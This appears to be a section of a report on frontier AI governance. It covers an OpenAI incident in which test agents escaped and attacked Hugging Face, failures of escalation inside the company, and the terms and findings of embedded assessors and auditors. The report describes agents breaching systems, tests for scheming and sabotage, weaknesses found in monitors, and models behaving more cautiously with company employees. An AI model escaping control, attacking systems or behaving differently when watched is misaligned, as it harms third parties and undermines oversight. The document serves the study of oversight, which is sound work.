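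The public also hears mostly about failures. If an engineer at another developer saw an agent reach the internet and stopped the test that afternoon, probably nobody outside the company would know. The OpenAI case shows one way a company with policies, alarms and trained responders can still fail to stop a dangerous test, but it can't show whether such failures are typical.

### Why the warnings failed

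One explanation is that OpenAI's checkpoints mainly protected the public from released models, but this danger arose during an internal test. The missing monitors and the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s limited coverage of internal models support this explanation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may also not cover the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

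The *Preparedness Framework* did, however, cover internal work on a Critical model. A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that outside experts thought the models in the attack might have qualified. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", yet it calls Astra the first model it has rated Critical. OpenAI could argue that many agents working together achieved more than the threshold was meant to measure.

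Another flaw in the policy was that OpenAI used hacking tests to find out whether a model needed stronger safeguards during development, even though a model dangerous enough to need them could do harm during the tests. A safer rule would treat every new frontier model as Critical until its first round of tests was over.

The gap in coverage explains why OpenAI lacked its best monitors, but not why staff let the test continue after other alarms had worked. Schedule pressure may explain that. The executives' emailed reply is direct evidence that the release schedule affected how they answered a safety warning. But no published document shows that anyone mentioned a deadline on 27 June or when the tests resumed in July. The main model in the attack had no release date, although OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time.

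The best-supported explanation for the events of June and July is weak escalation, meaning that warnings did not reach the people who could act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know what other staff had seen. It has also promised to specify who can stop a test, which suggests that this was unclear before. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises the missed warning signs and gaps in governance.

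But weak escalation is also a fairly comfortable explanation for OpenAI's executives, because it places the failure below them. It can't explain the emails, which reached the top of the company. The best reading of the evidence is that executives left a known gap in monitoring open, at least partly to keep to a schedule, and that poor communication among staff then kept later warnings from being acted on. The claim about executives is less certain, because it depends on a few emails that the public has not seen in full.

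Investigators may be able to settle the matter. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's did so later. The full emails would show which executives replied and what they knew. The on-call staff's messages from 27 June would show whether they worried about a deadline, misunderstood the danger or thought stopping the test was somebody else's job.

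## What outside auditors and embedded assessors can check

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts before the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI. An outsider who could read the company's records and question its employees might have confirmed or corrected that account. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's, though OpenAI gives its assessors much less access than that.

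Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why such access matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The two versions are consistent, but only a reader of the private one would have known how close the estimate was to two.

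### Four kinds of inspection

Companies and journalists use "audit" for at least four jobs, each requiring different access: testing a model, checking whether a company followed its own policy, certifying a management system, and investigating an incident.

To test a model, outsiders need access to it, computing power and time. They learn more if they can read its written reasoning and try a version without safeguards. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Its *Scheming research* reports that the group assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with other recent OpenAI models.

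Tests of a nearly finished model come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A tester also cannot learn from the model alone whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo would get more work if evaluators had wider access, but the events at OpenAI support its argument.

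To check whether a company followed its own policy, an assessor needs test results, approval records and conversations with the people who made the decisions. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

The assessor also needs enough time to read the records. Suppose a developer approved 100 internal uses of new models in a year, and three of them skipped the required review. An assessor who checked ten at random would have a 73% chance of missing all three. The assessor would have to check 54 to have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. An assessor can check every public release because there are few of them, but there may be too many internal uses to check them all.

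In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also checks the company's reasoning, which can be wrong even when the company follows every step of its policy. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. The finding was useful but came months after the report, too late to serve as a checkpoint for decisions Anthropic had already made.

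An auditor certifying a management system needs the company's procedures and a sample of its records, but usually not the model's weights. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now pair AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants test a company's controls over areas such as data security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the technical tests of AI agents are repeated every quarter. Such a certificate could help the retailer choose a chatbot vendor, but it would not settle whether a frontier developer should release a model.

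Investigating an incident demands the most access, because nobody knows in advance which records matter. Investigators need complete logs, the models involved, staff messages and the freedom to follow the evidence. METR and Redwood Research had much less when they examined the Hugging Face incident. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe the conditions:

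- Three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries.
- They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.
- They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.
- OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they received a much fuller set of data only on their last visit.

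The dates excluded the warning in late May and OpenAI's discovery of its own role on 20 July. So the researchers could explain a good deal about what the agents did, but they could not independently check how the company handled its earliest warning. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them, since no law required it to.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies were doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged similar access the same day.

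Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

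OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. The terms of two of them can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess the risks of models and the company's safety practices | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Look for models that undermine their developers' control |
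| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact sensitive material | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions; limits on using what employees say |
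| Levels of adoption it could verify | 3 to 5 | 4, for the tests it reviews | 4, for the tests and monitoring it reviews |

The last row assumes that each arrangement works as described. METR could read an approval at Anthropic, check who gave it and ask the staff involved whether the review had changed anything. Transluce could check whether OpenAI ran a test and whether the test was good, but its task doesn't cover decisions to delay a model.

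METR also has an assignment at OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. This work could verify level 4 for one important training run. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Its work could produce changes at level 5, but outsiders would learn of them only if Goodfire or OpenAI published them.

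Transluce, a nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

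Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and a temporary workspace. METR has traditionally not charged AI companies for its evaluations, and it announced that by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Goodfire is a business, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a firm can hardly be impartial about a client that might buy it.

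Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture raises a similar problem. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Claude. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

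Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had overruled a safety reviewer, and nobody had written it down, OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Employees may also be wary of talking after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff.

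The OpenAI pilots expire on their own. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The comparison with bank examiners is weak on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners after a bad report. Expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but the company could more quietly decline to renew the arrangement.

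Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release, so findings that aren't made public could still change a decision.

### What the assessors have found so far

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two documents based on extensive access to the company's private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

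Scoring a published policy could not produce this kind of result. It concerns one threshold and one set of models, and the assessor disagreed with the company on a point that the company would probably have preferred to win. The result verifies level 4, because Anthropic had made and documented an assessment, but it doesn't verify level 5. The public evidence doesn't show that METR influenced Anthropic's decision later that month to postpone training its next model.

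METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

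An earlier pilot gave companies more control over publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR assessed whole companies rather than single releases, so it could cover models that customers never see.

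Shorter visits have also uncovered faults. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. These exercises test whether a control works, so they can find faults that a reviewer of paperwork could easily miss.

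The four assessors at OpenAI have had little time to produce anything under the new agreements. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo's four months should end around March 2027.

### The auditors that six companies have promised to hire

Stan notes that the external auditors promised under the White House accord have no deadline to finish. Desai points out that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an audit firm might even review controls it had helped design.

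Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work could bring it customers. The criticism is still fair, because anyone can check that the definitions are missing from the accord. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. If these assessments are enough, a company could satisfy the audit clause with several narrow studies, none of which examines its controls as a whole.

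What these auditors could verify depends on their contracts. A signed contract shows only that the company hired someone. An auditor who reads the company's rules and interviews its managers could confirm levels 2 and 3. To confirm level 4, the auditor would need the records of individual reviews. To confirm level 5, the auditor would need to see what happened to systems that reviewers had questioned, including any the company never released.

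Even a good contract leaves the company choosing and paying its own inspector, so an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle. Assessors who take no fee may also grow too close to the people they assess. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, called embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview with Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

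Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. If each of the six signatories wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 experts in total, whom the developers also compete to hire. Chiodo also argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million files can be useless.

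Assessment methods may be a harder problem than staffing. In August Transluce reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who they think they are talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. An embedded assessor using an employee's account could therefore see unusually good behaviour. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not really know how to solve this problem.

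### Proposals for making audits more trustworthy

Other industries have faced most of these problems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows several of their solutions. It proposes that auditors earn accreditation, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. It also proposes standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

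Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from a larger audit industry. But Brundage and colleagues are frank about what audits can't yet do. They define four grades of assurance and place the best current audits at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest grade. The methods for the top two grades don't exist yet, so even a careful auditor still has to trust the company's honesty to some extent.

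Accreditation would help a company or regulator tell competent auditors from bad ones, but it would not create more experts quickly, and strict entry rules could make the shortage worse. Regularly rotating assessors would weaken their friendships with staff, but it would also replace them just as they have learned how the company works. A developer could lose less of that knowledge by keeping the same auditing organisation and rotating its individual assessors.

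How auditors are paid is easier to change. Suppose six developers each paid $10 million a year into a fund, and an independent board used the money to hire auditors and assign them to developers. A developer that disliked a report could not withhold the fee or choose a friendlier firm next time. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports this approach, although the researchers also paid the auditors for accuracy and rechecked their work. AI companies could create such a fund without a law, but any of them could leave it.

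Pooled payment would not guarantee access either. METR had evidence from Anthropic that it could not publish, and OpenAI limited what investigators could see after the Hugging Face attack. A government could require companies to answer an auditor's questions, preserve records and justify each redaction to an official who had read the original. Companies would have reason to worry about leaks. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having auditors work in a secure room on the company's premises would reduce that risk without letting the company decide which findings the regulator may see.
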